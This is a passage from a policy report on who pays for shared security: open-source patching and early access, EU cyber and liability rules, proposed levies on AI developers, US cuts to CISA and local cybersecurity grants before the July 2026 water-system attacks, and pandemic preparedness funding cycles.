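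Early access to fixes has a precedent in Linux distributions, which are complete operating systems built from open-source parts. Their producers already receive some fixes in advance through a private mailing list and use the time to prepare updates, so their users can install the fix as soon as it becomes public. By contrast, a bank that receives a fix early mostly protects itself, so the case for giving it priority depends on how much damage a break-in would do to everyone else.

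Whether early access is worthwhile also depends on how likely attackers are to find the flaw by themselves. Suppose 10,000 organisations use the compression library and each takes a week to install a patch. Once the patch is public, attackers break into 1% of the unpatched organisations each day. Giving 200 members the patch a week early would prevent about 14 break-ins. But if attackers discover the flaw during that week and quietly break into 0.1% of the 10,000 organisations each day, delaying the public patch would cause about 70 break-ins. With these numbers, early access prevents more break-ins than it causes only if the chance of such a discovery is below 20%.

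AI strengthens both sides of this argument by making it easier to turn patches into attacks and to find hidden flaws. Corbet, responding to the launch of Akrites, doubted that a flaw is still secret once AI models can find it, and suggested that confidentiality might just delay the fix. One reader replied that this would no longer be true once the easy flaws were gone. In March the security firm Mandiant found that patches arrived an average of seven days after attackers began using a flaw. That average covers only flaws that attackers used, so it doesn't measure how often they find one during an embargo, but it makes long delays hard to justify.

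Critics of paid access also worry that shared software will become a club good, available only to those who pay. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, has written that open-source security "cannot become only a premium enterprise service". The bigger risk is that private patches never make it back to the original project. Giving paying customers a short head start before a public release doesn't quite make security a premium service.

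A maintainer who no longer supports a five-year-old version of a program has no reason to accept patches for it, so a company that sells those patches isn't necessarily withholding anything from the project, though it could still publish them for others to use. Gold Eagle might help, since Cybersecurity Dive suggests it could tell operators about patches that users have written for unsupported versions.

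A body that sells early access has a financial reason to prolong the delay before wider release, because a longer head start is worth more to its members. But if members get nothing that non-members don't, some may stop paying, as Mancur Olson's theory of groups predicts. Limiting the delay to a fixed few days would reduce the conflict, as would giving hospitals and water utilities free early access, provided they had the staff to use it.

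### Duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union has gone further and made some companies legally responsible for repairs. Its Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 covers most hardware and software sold in the EU, and most of its duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers, including companies that sell software under their own name, will have to check the components they use and deal with flaws throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years. They will generally have to provide security updates for free. Companies that break the main rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

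In the example, each of the 300 vendors that sells in the EU would have to deal with the flaw in its own product. A vendor that discovered the flaw would have to tell the volunteer, and if it wrote a fix, it would have to share the code. This rule addresses the problem of companies repairing their own copies but not the original. It doesn't require the other vendors to share the cost, though, and the volunteer still has to review whatever vendors send.

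The Act places lighter duties on nonprofits. An organisation that provides lasting support for open-source software intended for commercial use, as the Apache Software Foundation does, can count as an "open-source software steward". Stewards must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report certain exploited flaws and serious incidents, but the authorities can't fine them. Volunteers who don't make a business of their software have no duties under the Act. This seems right, because an unpaid volunteer who faced a legal duty could simply quit.

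The Act might eventually bring projects some income. It allows the European Commission to create voluntary schemes for certifying the security of open-source software, and manufacturers could pay for the certification. One certificate could spare hundreds of companies from checking the same library separately, but that includes companies that waited for someone else to pay.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting. They must warn ENISA and a national response team within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, send more detail within 72 hours, and send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These duties also cover products that were on the market before the Act.

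Security companies quickly saw a market in the reporting rules. ReversingLabs, which sells tools for inspecting software, now tells executives that they need evidence from the finished product because the rules are in force. So far the rules give manufacturers more reason to buy monitoring and keep good records than to pay maintainers.

It also does not cover most of the backlog. Attackers had not exploited 440 of the 442 CVEs that Garrity traced to Anthropic, so this rule would not require reports on them, however serious they were. Reports on exploited flaws can also reach the authorities before a fix exists. Dozens of security specialists objected to this in an open letter in 2023, warning that governments might misuse the information or hackers might steal it.

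### Software liability

Another way to make vendors pay is to let people sue them for the harm that insecure software causes. Most software contracts exclude or limit such claims, and US courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses when no contract allows it. In 2023 the Biden administration proposed a law to hold vendors liable if they failed to take reasonable care. The proposal would have protected companies that followed approved security practices, and it aimed to hold the seller of the finished product responsible instead of the open-source developer. Congress did not pass such a law before Biden left office.

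The benefit of liability is clearest when many vendors share a component. Suppose a patch for the compression library costs $30,000, and each of the 300 vendors expects to lose $5,000 if the flaw stays open. Fixing it would avoid $1.5 million in losses overall, but no vendor would save enough to pay for the patch alone. Now suppose each vendor's customers expect to lose another $100,000, and the vendor is liable for those losses. Any one vendor would then save more than the patch costs, even if the other 299 paid nothing.

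A court would need some standard of care. It could ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it was expected to prevent. In the example, a $30,000 patch that prevents $105,000 in losses is clearly worthwhile. In a real case, nobody knows the probability of an attack so precisely, and almost all complex software has flaws. A list of approved practices makes the law more predictable, but companies may follow the list and ignore dangers it omits.

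It can also be hard to say who caused the damage. A criminal carried out the attack, the vendor shipped the flaw, and the hospital may have waited two months to install the update. Fully compensating the hospital would give it less reason to patch promptly, which is Varian's argument for a negligence rule.

A company that scans its products with AI might find 500 flaws and have time to fix only 100. If one of the remaining 400 leads to a break-in, the scan results could become evidence that the company knew about the danger. A badly designed rule would therefore make it safer for companies not to scan. Legislators could avoid this by protecting companies that scan regularly and repair the worst flaws first, though someone would have to check that they had done so honestly.

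The EU is introducing a limited form of liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. People can claim for injury, damage to their property and the loss of personal data files without proving negligence. Businesses can't use it to recover lost income, so a hospital that had to cancel a week of appointments would need another basis for its claim. Open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a product can be liable for damage the product causes.

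### Charging the AI developers

Easterly also wants frontier developers to contribute. She has called on the US and its allies to create a $1 billion "Great Refactor Fund", with money from AI companies at its core. According to ReversingLabs, she argues that companies whose models find flaws on an industrial scale should help repair them on the same scale. Her idea builds on a 2025 proposal by the AI policy researchers Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry to use AI to translate about 100 million lines of old code into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors.

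By the end of 2028, Easterly wants the fund to map and test one billion lines of critical code, protect the riskiest 250 million, and rewrite, mathematically verify or continuously secure at least 100 million. Spending the whole budget on that last goal would provide only $10 a line. That is very little for code that people write and review carefully, so the plan relies on AI to do most of the work. The fund would also pay maintainers and reviewers, who would have to approve what the AI produced.

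Ronald Lewis of the security company Black Duck fears a cycle in which AI finds doubtful flaws, writes fixes for them and introduces new flaws in the process. Denis Calderone of Suzu Labs supports making AI companies pay, but points out that a map of all critical open-source code would be hard to build and would start going out of date almost immediately. These objections apply to any large programme of automated repair, whoever pays for it. They are good reasons to release the money in stages and test whether the early rewrites are safer than the code they replaced.

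Whether AI developers should pay is a separate question. They didn't write the old flaws, and their models also help defenders. Suppose a new model causes $500 million in extra losses from attacks but prevents $700 million in others. A levy based only on the extra losses would penalise a product that reduces total losses by $200 million. It could also delay the release of tools that defenders need.

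An AI model can help some people while harming others. A bank with a large security team can use the model to fix its software, while a volunteer maintainer gets more bug reports and a small clinic faces more attacks. The model's developer can charge the bank but doesn't have to pay for the clinic's losses. This is a reason for developers to contribute to shared defences even if their models do more good than harm, though it doesn't establish how much they should pay.

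A levy on AI developers could also fall on the wrong companies. Software vendors have saved enormous sums by using open-source libraries, and they decide whether to install fixes in their products. A developer that carefully vets its users might have to pay, while one in another country releases a similar model to everyone and pays nothing. If the careful developer raises its prices, some customers will switch to the other. An international agreement would help, and so might a lower rate for developers that can show they limit misuse.

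Calderone argues that companies' obligations should grow with their influence, as they have for Microsoft, Google and AWS because so much of the economy now depends on those companies. He complains that Anthropic offered far more through Glasswing for finding flaws than for repairing them. Anthropic's newer Defender Advantage Fund supports patching, but only with credits. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo argues on commercial grounds that paying to prevent a major AI-driven attack on infrastructure may be good business, since such an attack could slow the adoption of AI.

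Easterly's $1 billion fund would be 80 times the size of the $12.5 million that companies pooled in March. But it could accept computing power and engineers' time as well as money, so its rules would need to set a minimum share in cash.

A temporary charge on AI developers is easier to defend than a permanent one. Their models are exposing decades' worth of flaws within a few years, and volunteers can't handle that surge without help. After the surge, libraries will still need routine upkeep, and the vendors that profit from them every year have a stronger obligation than AI developers to pay for it.

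## Government grants for local cyber defence and the United States cuts of 2025

When hackers disrupt a town's waterworks, the town is responsible for repairing it, because it owns the plant and answers to the people who drink the water. But it often lacks the money or expertise to defend computer-controlled pumps. The US government used to provide some help through free services, shared monitoring and grants. Much of that help shrank or expired in 2025. In July 2026, hackers disrupted water systems in at least seven states.

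### Why a town spends so little

The US has about 150,000 water systems, and 93% of them serve fewer than 3,000 people, according to Axios' *Cyberattacks against U.S. water supply inspire policymakers, system operators* (2023). If a security specialist costs $120,000 a year, hiring one would add about $170 to each household's annual bill in Braham, a Minnesota town with about 1,700 residents and perhaps 700 households, but only 17 cents in a city a thousand times larger. Twenty towns of Braham's size could share a specialist for less than $9 per household, but someone would have to organise the arrangement.

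The risk to any one town also looks small. Suppose hackers disrupt 150 of the 150,000 systems each year and each attack costs the town $200,000. The average town's expected loss is then $200 a year, and the Gordon-Loeb rule, where it holds, would cap its spending at about $74. On these numbers, the town spends too little only because some of the harm falls on people elsewhere, not because it is careless.

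The attackers may want to cause that outside harm. Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official, suspects Iran of the July attacks. In NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026), he argues that Iran was showing it could cut off water to military sites and data centres and weaken public trust in the government. Almost none of that harm falls on Braham's ratepayers. An attacker who only wants to frighten people can also pick whichever plants are easiest to break into, so water security is partly a weakest-link good.

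Some protection costs very little. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told NPR that he had kept remote-access technology out of his plant because securing it would take too much time, money and expertise. Other operators have neglected basic precautions. In 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) warned that 70% of the water systems it had inspected did not fully comply with the Safe Drinking Water Act. NBC Connecticut's *America's drinking water is facing attack* reports that some still had default passwords or let former employees log in. The EPA didn't say how many of the noncompliant systems had these weaknesses.

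The problem also affects larger towns. The EPA identified critical or high-risk flaws in 97 drinking water systems that together serve about 26.6 million people, according to Help Net Security's *It's time to sound the alarm on water sector cybersecurity* (2025). These systems serve an average of 274,000 people each, so most of the utilities could probably afford a cybersecurity specialist. A legal duty might work better for them than a grant. The EPA tried to make states ask about cybersecurity during their routine sanitation inspections, but withdrew the rule after a court challenge.

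### Federal help before 2025

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, offered public bodies free scans of their internet-facing systems, free assessments, and advice from its regional staff. MS-ISAC, the information-sharing centre for state and local governments, sent warnings and ran shared monitoring. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) gave MS-ISAC this role in 2010, and the nonprofit Center for Internet Security operates it. Federal money made membership free.

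Monitoring is well suited to sharing because a team that spots a new attack on one county's network can warn all the others at almost no extra cost. A county that watches only its own network doesn't learn about a new attack until it is attacked itself.

A scan can find an exposed pump controller, but replacing it takes equipment and labour. Congress created the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program in 2021 to help pay for both. *Cybersecurity*, an April 2025 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, reports funding of $1 billion over four years: $200 million in the 2022 fiscal year, $400 million in 2023, $300 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2025.

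### Following one grant dollar

In the 2023 round, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) managed the money and CISA reviewed the states' plans for spending it. The states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico were each guaranteed at least 1% of the year's total, and four smaller territories were guaranteed 0.25% each. These guarantees took up 53% of the total before population was considered. Risk did not affect the split. Congress asked CISA for a study of a risk-based formula by 30 September 2024, but CISA had not delivered it when GAO reported.

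To receive a grant, a state must set up a planning committee, write a cybersecurity plan covering 16 required elements, and then propose projects that fit the plan. Within 45 days of receiving the money, it must pass at least 80% to local governments, including a guaranteed share for rural communities, which GAO puts at 25%.

Recipients must also contribute. In 2023 their share was 20% of a project's cost, or 25 cents for each federal dollar. The 80 cents of each federal dollar that reached local governments would therefore require another 20 cents, giving a total of one dollar to spend. That could go towards the small hardware keys that employees use to verify their identity at login, which GAO lists among the planned purchases.

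The required contribution rose from 10% in 2022 to 40% by 2025, according to OpenGrants, a company that helps organisations find grants. For a $50,000 project, that is an increase from $5,000 to $20,000. A town that can't find $20,000 doesn't get the $30,000 grant unless the state pays the town's share or the town qualifies for a hardship waiver.

States differ in what they let towns buy with grant money. In Pennsylvania, local governments apply to the state, which in the 2025 round reimburses them only for a cybersecurity assessment, according to the Pennsylvania Emergency Management Agency's *Apply for a Cybersecurity Grant*. Assessments are a sensible first step for a state that doesn't know where its weaknesses are, but they don't fix those weaknesses. A town that learns it needs a new firewall will have to pay for it some other way.

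### Slow money and unmeasured results

By August 2024, almost two years after DHS announced it, the programme had paid out about $172 million for 839 projects, or 29% of the $600 million scheduled for the first two years. Nearly every eligible state and territory had applied for and been awarded a grant, but only 33 had projects approved.

Some of the delay was deliberate, as DHS wanted states to spend the first year planning, and each award allows four years for the work. States could also apply with their projects marked "to be determined", and DHS then held the money until they had decided. The 45-day rule didn't shorten this wait, because the 45 days start only when the state receives the funds.

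The 839 projects cost an average of $205,000. GAO's breakdown shows only roughly what the money bought, because 333 projects, worth about $75 million, fell into more than one category.

| Type of project | Projects | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrading equipment | 187 | $22 million |
| Monitoring for intrusions | 43 | $22 million |
| Assessing risks | 94 | $20 million |
| Training staff | 69 | $15 million |
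| Hiring cybersecurity contractors | 34 | $8 million |
| Stronger login checks | 43 | $4 million |
| Responding to and recovering from attacks | 11 | $1.25 million |

Projects devoted to response or recovery (the last row) received less than 1% of the money, though some of the mixed projects may have included recovery work. That share is surprisingly small. Braham's operators restored the water within hours because they could run the pump by hand, and preparations of that kind limit the damage from attacks that nobody foresaw.

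GAO found that FEMA and CISA had followed the law when they reviewed the applications it sampled, but it did not test whether the recipients were harder to attack afterwards. The states' own accounts come closer to measuring results. Tennessee's chief information officer, Kristin Darby, told Congress in May 2026 that the programme had helped secure nearly 90,000 devices on local government networks, according to MeriTalk's *State Tech Officials Urge Congress To Renew Cybersecurity Grants*. Her Maryland counterpart, Katie Savage, told StateScoop that her state was using the money to assess and fix security in "40 different counties". Maryland has 23 counties, so she presumably included towns or other local bodies. Both officials wanted the grants to continue, and neither figure measures how many break-ins the work prevented.

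### What changed in 2025 and 2026

| Support | At the start of 2025 | What changed | Late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA staff | About 3,700 posts | About 1,000 people left in the first half of 2025, and more by the end of the year | Nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025; hiring under way |
| CISA budget | Close to $3 billion a year | The administration proposed large cuts for 2026 and again for 2027 | A proposal to cut another $385 million and 867 posts |
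| MS-ISAC | Federally funded, with free membership | CISA withdrew about $10 million a year in March 2025 and ended its agreement on 30 September | Paid membership; a Senate bill would restore federal funding |
| Grant programme | Final $100 million due that year | Authority lapsed on 30 September 2025; Congress extended it in 2026 without new money | No new money; towns still spending earlier awards |
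| 2015 information-sharing law | In force | Lapsed on 1 October 2025, and again for a few days early in 2026 | In force until 11 December 2026 |

The staff cuts at CISA were the sharpest change. In April 2025, Temple-Raston and Smalley reported a plan to remove about 1,300 people, including contractors (*Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA*). The proposed budget for fiscal year 2026 would have cut the agency from 3,732 posts to 2,649. Many employees left before Congress could decide, about 600 of them through a second buyout offer, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*.

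The administration has since partly reversed course. In June 2026 the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said CISA probably needed around 600 more people. On 25 November the White House announced that the agency had added more than 200 and expected over 400 more, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. Even if all of them join, CISA will still have several hundred fewer employees than in January 2025. The hiring also conflicts with the administration's 2027 budget proposal, which would eliminate 867 posts at the agency.

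The grant programme's annual funding fell from $279.9 million in 2024 to about $92 million in 2025, mainly because the law of 2021 had scheduled a drop from $300 million to $100 million, not because of that year's cuts. The amounts offered were only about 7% and 8% below the scheduled figures. Congress did not replace the programme when the schedule ran out.

Accounts of the grant programme's status seem to conflict. SC Media's *NASCIO urges Congress to reauthorize grant program and address AI governance* reports that it expired in September 2025 without a renewal, while MeriTalk reported in May that Congress had reauthorised it but not funded it. OpenGrants' account could reconcile the two, since it says Congress extended the programme's legal authority to September 2026 without appropriating new money. For a town seeking a new grant, the effect is the same as if the programme had expired.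 A longer renewal passed the House but stalled in the Senate.

The 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act protects companies that share information about attacks from certain lawsuits, antitrust claims and public-records requests, but it provides no funding. The law expired after ten years, during a government shutdown. In November 2025 it was extended to 30 January 2026 (Perkins Coie, *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015*, 2025). It then lapsed again, and the president signed a retroactive renewal on 3 February (Brown, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026).

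Congress passed another short extension of the cyber information-sharing law in September. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, had held up a long renewal over free-speech concerns. The House has put a ten-year extension into its annual defence bill, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version of the bill by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

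### Who has filled the gap

MS-ISAC now has to charge for services it used to provide for free. A fee is most likely to drive out the smallest members, which have the least money and may have nobody on staff who reads the warnings. Their departure also hurts the remaining members, because the centre then has fewer networks in which it might spot a new attack. A state could prevent this by buying membership for all its towns.

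Federal money can still reach MS-ISAC indirectly. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*, state and local governments can now use federal cybersecurity grants to pay for MS-ISAC membership and services. That helps while old awards last, but it leaves less money for equipment, and funding for both would run out at the same time. Separately, the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced in September that OpenAI had supplied its models for a pilot with some MS-ISAC members.

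GAO asked officials from seven states and two territories how they would keep projects going. Those from three states stressed the need to renew the programme. Others planned to look for different federal grants or for state and local funds, though several said this would not be enough. The nine interviews are not nationally representative, and they took place before the cuts.

Some states can pay for their own cyber defence. In June 2025 Texas created a state Cyber Command with about $135 million. This wasn't a direct replacement for the federal programme, which had not yet lapsed, and few states could raise that much. In November 2026, technology leaders from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still pressing Congress for the grants, according to StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026). CDW, which owns the magazine, sells technology and would benefit if states had more to spend. Still,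 the request suggests that even Florida and New York, two of the largest states, had not adequately replaced the federal money.

*Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO's congressional priorities* (Quinlan, 2026) reports that renewing the grants is the top request to Congress from NASCIO, the association of state chief information officers. NASCIO and other associations want $300 million a year, according to SC Media's *State and local governments request $300 million for cybersecurity grants* (2026). If local governments received 80% of that, an even split among the country's roughly 90,000 counties, towns, school districts and other local bodies would give each about $2,700. Renewed grants would therefore do the most good if states used them to buy services for many towns at once, as Tennessee seems to have done.

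Braun's Project Franklin, run with the hacking conference DEF CON and the National Rural Water Association, also sends volunteer experts to rural utilities. Chris Hughes, one of two operators in Cavendish, Vermont, took part in the pilot. "I'm the only door between you know, the Iranians, and our water system," he told NPR. A volunteer's visit can teach an operator to close the most obvious gaps, but it doesn't provide ongoing monitoring.

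### The water attacks of July 2026

Between 26 and 28 July, towns across Minnesota reported trouble at their water plants. Braham's pump stopped, and residents conserved water and relied on a storage tank until workers took manual control. Maple Plain briefly declared an emergency. Clayton County, outside Atlanta, told people to boil their water after a pump station failed. New Jersey and Michigan also had outages.

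Shea (2026) reports in *Minnesota water systems hit in cyberattacks said to reach seven states* that the attacks affected more than 30 systems in Minnesota alone. The FBI confirmed similar attacks in at least seven states. Rob Lee, who runs the industrial security firm Dragos, told NPR that he couldn't recall so many targets being disrupted at once. But the hackers did not contaminate the water, and Braham's supply was back within a couple of hours.

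By mid-August the US government had not officially blamed anyone. Iran was the main suspect, because the two countries were at war and hackers linked to Iran had attacked American water systems before. One expert who spoke to NPR anonymously described intelligence linking the attacks to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. No known Iranian group had claimed responsibility.

### Did the cuts make the attacks worse?

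The 2026 attacks came after the cuts, but the timing alone is weak evidence that the cuts contributed to them. In late 2023, when CISA still had its full workforce and the grants were available, an Iranian-backed group attacked 12 American water utilities that used Israeli-made equipment. The 2026 campaign was much larger, but the difference could be due to a war, more exposed equipment or better attack tools as easily as to weaker defences.

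The information-sharing law was in force throughout July, so its lapses can't have prevented anyone from sharing a warning that month. The first lapse, of about six weeks, seems to have had a limited effect on information sharing, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*. Companies may have expected Congress to restore the protections, as it did. A longer lapse could be more damaging, particularly for Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse for software flaws, which industry groups argue depends on the law.

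The end of new grants is also an unlikely cause. States still had money from earlier rounds, and Pennsylvania's assessments under the 2025 round can continue until August 2029. The programme also never focused on water systems. GAO mentions one project to help protect the computerised devices that a sample of localities use for water, and many more projects for offices and schools.

Lost staff and lost MS-ISAC membership are more plausible causes. CISA did issue warnings, publishing advice on Iranian-linked hackers in April and updating it days before the attacks. Senator Elissa Slotkin said at a hearing in November that CISA had also identified a threat to water systems in July and briefed states, including Michigan. Michigan still had outages. *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that CISA urged utilities to take exposed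 systems offline after the attacks.

The weak point was probably getting local operators to read and understand the warning. WaterISAC, a separate information-sharing group for the water industry, quickly held a call for its roughly 400 members, but the United States has 150,000 water systems. An operator who also repairs the pipes may not read a federal advisory, or may not realise that it describes a device in their own plant. A regional CISA adviser who knows the town can phone and explain. If that adviser took a buyout in 2025, the town may have left the device online.

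Nobody has shown that this happened. In June, Senator Mark Warner asked CISA whether the cuts had weakened its regional support (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Sen. Warner probes whether cyber agency workforce cuts weakened state support*). In August, five House Democrats asked GAO to study the losses because Congress knew too little about them (Geller, 2026, *House Democrats ask GAO to study CISA workforce cuts*). A useful study would compare towns that lost an adviser or left MS-ISAC with similar towns that did not, and check which still had exposed equipment in July. If the rates of exposure were similar in both groups, the critics' case against the cuts would be considerably weaker.

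### The argument over the cuts

The administration argues that CISA had drifted from its mission. Officials accuse the agency of helping to censor conservative views through its work on misinformation, and want it to focus on defending federal networks and critical infrastructure. CISA's October 2026 strategy prioritises the infrastructure whose loss would do the most damage, according to The Vanguard USA's *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review* (2026).

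A dispute over misinformation could justify closing the offices that worked on it, but it is a poor reason to lose the people who advise waterworks. At the November hearing, Slotkin complained that the 2027 budget would cut several programmes, including the one behind July's briefings. MeriTalk's *Trump's CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats* reports that Michael LoSapio, the nominee to lead CISA, would not commit to keeping that programme. He said, "I don't necessarily believe more money means more security," and wanted to study the agency's needs first.

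LoSapio has a point, because nobody knows much about what the grants achieved. But nobody measured what the departing staff had achieved either, so the same objection applies to the savings. Giving priority to the most important infrastructure is also sensible if the aim is to limit the damage from any one attack. It does less for Braham, which will never rank highly on a national list but is the sort of place that an attacker looking for easy targets will find.

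The administration also complains of duplication, with some justification. GAO's *Federal Grants* found 27 other federal programmes that state and local governments could use for cybersecurity. Ten of them had provided about $827 million for it between the 2019 and 2022 fiscal years, not far below the $1 billion set aside for the dedicated programme. However, none of these programmes was designed for cybersecurity. A county that applies to a general emergency fund has to weigh cybersecurity against needs such as fire engines, which residents are more likely to notice.

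The administration also thinks states and towns should take more responsibility for their own preparedness. Congress accepted a version of this view in 2021, when it designed the grants to shrink as recipients' contributions grew. Colin Ahern, New York's security director, objects to making states "manage nation-state risks while our federal partners step back". His objection is strongest where the harm crosses state lines. Although a town should pay to protect its own billing records, it has little reason to pay to prevent wider harm, such as a propaganda victory for Iran.

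Members of both parties supported renewing the grants. Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, introduced the House renewal bill but told the May hearing that "reauthorization alone is not enough" and that he also wanted improvements. Delia Ramirez, a Democrat, also called for renewal and complained that CISA had about 1,100 vacancies.

### Legal duties in the European Union

The European Union relies more on legal duties. Its NIS2 Directive requires member states to make important organisations, including water suppliers, manage their cybersecurity risks and report serious incidents. National authorities can inspect these organisations and fine them. Water suppliers pay for the work themselves, usually through customers' bills, so protection doesn't depend on an annual appropriation.

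An American version of NIS2 would suit the 97 water systems with serious flaws that serve an average of 274,000 people each. These systems can spread the cost across many customers, and a legal duty is harder to put off than an optional grant application. But NIS2 generally exempts organisations with fewer than 50 employees and annual turnover of no more than €10 million, and a similar threshold would exempt most American water systems.

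The exemption makes sense because employing its own specialist would cost Braham about $170 per household a year, while sharing one among 20 such towns would cost less than $9. A duty alone doesn't bring those towns together, but a state could do so for about $120,000 a year, less than the average project under the federal grants.

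## The rise and fall of pandemic preparedness money

Pandemic defences depend on national budgets even more than waterworks do, because no town could keep enough smallpox vaccine for the whole country and companies wouldn't make it without a buyer. Governments tend to pay for these defences in a cycle. An outbreak frightens legislators into passing an emergency appropriation on top of the regular yearly budget, and agencies rush to sign contracts with whoever can deliver. When the outbreak fades, the money runs out or the legislature takes back what is left. Health departments then lay off the people they hired, and the factories that filled the emergency orders lose their main customer, so everyone has to hire and build again when the next outbreak arrives.

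### Emergency money and regular money

In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. According to *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, a $2.9 billion appropriation against bioterrorism followed in January 2002. Many of the country's roughly 2,000 public health laboratories bought equipment and hired staff, but their spending surged only briefly. *Chemical or Biological Terrorist Attacks* reports that a further $4.6 billion followed in June to stockpile medicines and vaccines and secure water systems.

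Congress has responded to later outbreaks in the same way.

| Outbreak | Emergency money | When Congress passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax letters | $2.9 billion | January 2002 |
| H1N1 flu | About $7.7 billion | June 2009 |
| Ebola in West Africa | About $5.4 billion | December 2014 |
| Zika | $1.1 billion | September 2016 |
| COVID-19 | $8.3 billion in the first law, and trillions of dollars in all, mostly economic relief | From March 2020 |

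Much of this money went to fighting the outbreak at the time, so the sums don't show how much was spent on preparedness. The money also arrived late. Congress took seven months to approve the Zika money after President Obama asked for it, and in the meantime officials used more than $500 million left over from Ebola.

The regular budget was shrinking during some of the same years. *Public health prevention and emergency preparedness funding in the United States* (Sen-Crowe, McKenney and Elkbuli, 2020) found that the federal programme that prepares hospitals for emergencies lost funding between 2003 and 2018. Public health and preparedness funding at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) fell between 2011 and 2020. *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson, 2017) estimated that all federal health security programmes together would receive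 about $12.9 billion in the 2017 fiscal year, almost $800 million less than the year before. The government did not officially track this total.

Emergency funding fell quickly after COVID-19. Congress took back about $27 billion of unspent pandemic funds in 2023. In March 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) cancelled about $11.4 billion in pandemic grants to state and local health bodies on the grounds that the pandemic was over. But some health departments were using the grants to pay laboratory staff who also tested for other diseases. Courts blocked some of the cancellations.

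Regular funding for medical countermeasures has held up better. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), part of HHS, manages the largest share. Its Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) helps companies take promising products through trials. Project BioShield, which BARDA also runs, supports the final stages of development and buys the first supplies. The Strategic National Stockpile then stores them, along with ancillary supplies that it can send to the states (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The table combines the 2025 and 2026 amounts from ASPR (2026) with the 2027 request in ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026).

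| Millions of dollars, by fiscal year | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA research | 1,015 | 1,050 | 760 |
| Project BioShield | 825 | 850 | 725 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 980 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pandemic influenza | 308 | 308 | 308 |
| Hospital preparedness agreements | 240 | 240 | 0 |
| Pandemic preparedness and biodefense | 2 | 2 | 327 |

The large increase in the last row would pay for a reserve of the active ingredients in essential medicines. ASPR's summary of the request shows a $396 million cut for BARDA, but $106 million of that is salaries that the request moves to another line, so the real cut would be $290 million, or 28%.

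The administration asked for $2.8 billion for ASPR in 2026, and Congress provided $3.7 billion. Congress may reject the cuts for 2027 too. But the administration has now tried two years running to abolish the programme that funds hospital preparedness, so hospitals that depend on this money take a risk when they hire permanent staff. The 2027 request would also abolish the Medical Reserve Corps, which organises more than 260,000 volunteers for about $6 million a year, or $24 each.

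### Why countermeasures lack a market

A company that develops a new painkiller can expect demand for it every year. But nobody has caught smallpox since the 1970s, so a smallpox vaccine will protect people from smallpox only if an attack or an accident brings the disease back. Until then, almost the only customers are governments that want to stockpile it.

Suppose a virus has a 3% chance of causing an outbreak each year. The chance of at least one outbreak in ten years is about 26%. If a vaccine costs $500 million to develop and is certain to work, its developer would need to earn about $1.9 billion from an outbreak to break even, on average, over the decade. If only one attempt in four succeeds, the developer would need about $7.6 billion.

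The company may not be able to charge that much when the outbreak comes. During the anthrax attacks, the US government wanted a large supply of Bayer's antibiotic Cipro. The health secretary threatened to override Bayer's patent, and the company cut its price from $1.77 a tablet to 95 cents. The government had good reason to bargain hard, but investors who expect it to do so in every crisis will put less money into the next antibiotic.

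COVID-19 showed that a pandemic can be very profitable for vaccine makers. BioSpace's *FDA’s Makary Backs mRNA Vaccines* (2026) puts peak sales at $37.8 billion for the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech and $18.4 billion for Moderna's. But the companies earned this money after the outbreak had begun and governments had promised to buy. A company choosing a project between pandemics doesn't know which virus will cause the next one, or whether it will come before the company's patents expire.

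### Paying for research or for results

Governments can make up for the missing market in two ways. Push funding pays for research costs in advance, whether or not the research succeeds. Pull funding pays only for a successful product. Suppose again that an attempt costs $500 million and one in four succeeds. A company that relied entirely on a prize would need $2 billion to break even:

prize needed = cost of an attempt ÷ chance of success = $500 million ÷ 0.25 = $2 billion

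On average, push and pull funding cost the government the same amount here. It can pay $500 million for the attempt, or promise a $2 billion prize and pay it one time in four. With push funding, taxpayers lose the money when a project fails, and officials have to judge which projects to fund. With a prize, investors take the loss, and the company has a strong reason to drop a failing project early.

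A prize works only if the company trusts the government to pay years later. The next table shows how much doubt costs.

| Research costs the government pays in advance | Prize needed if payment is certain | Prize needed if the company sees a 30% risk of cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2 billion | $2.86 billion |
| $250 million | $1 billion | $1.43 billion |
| $500 million | None | None |

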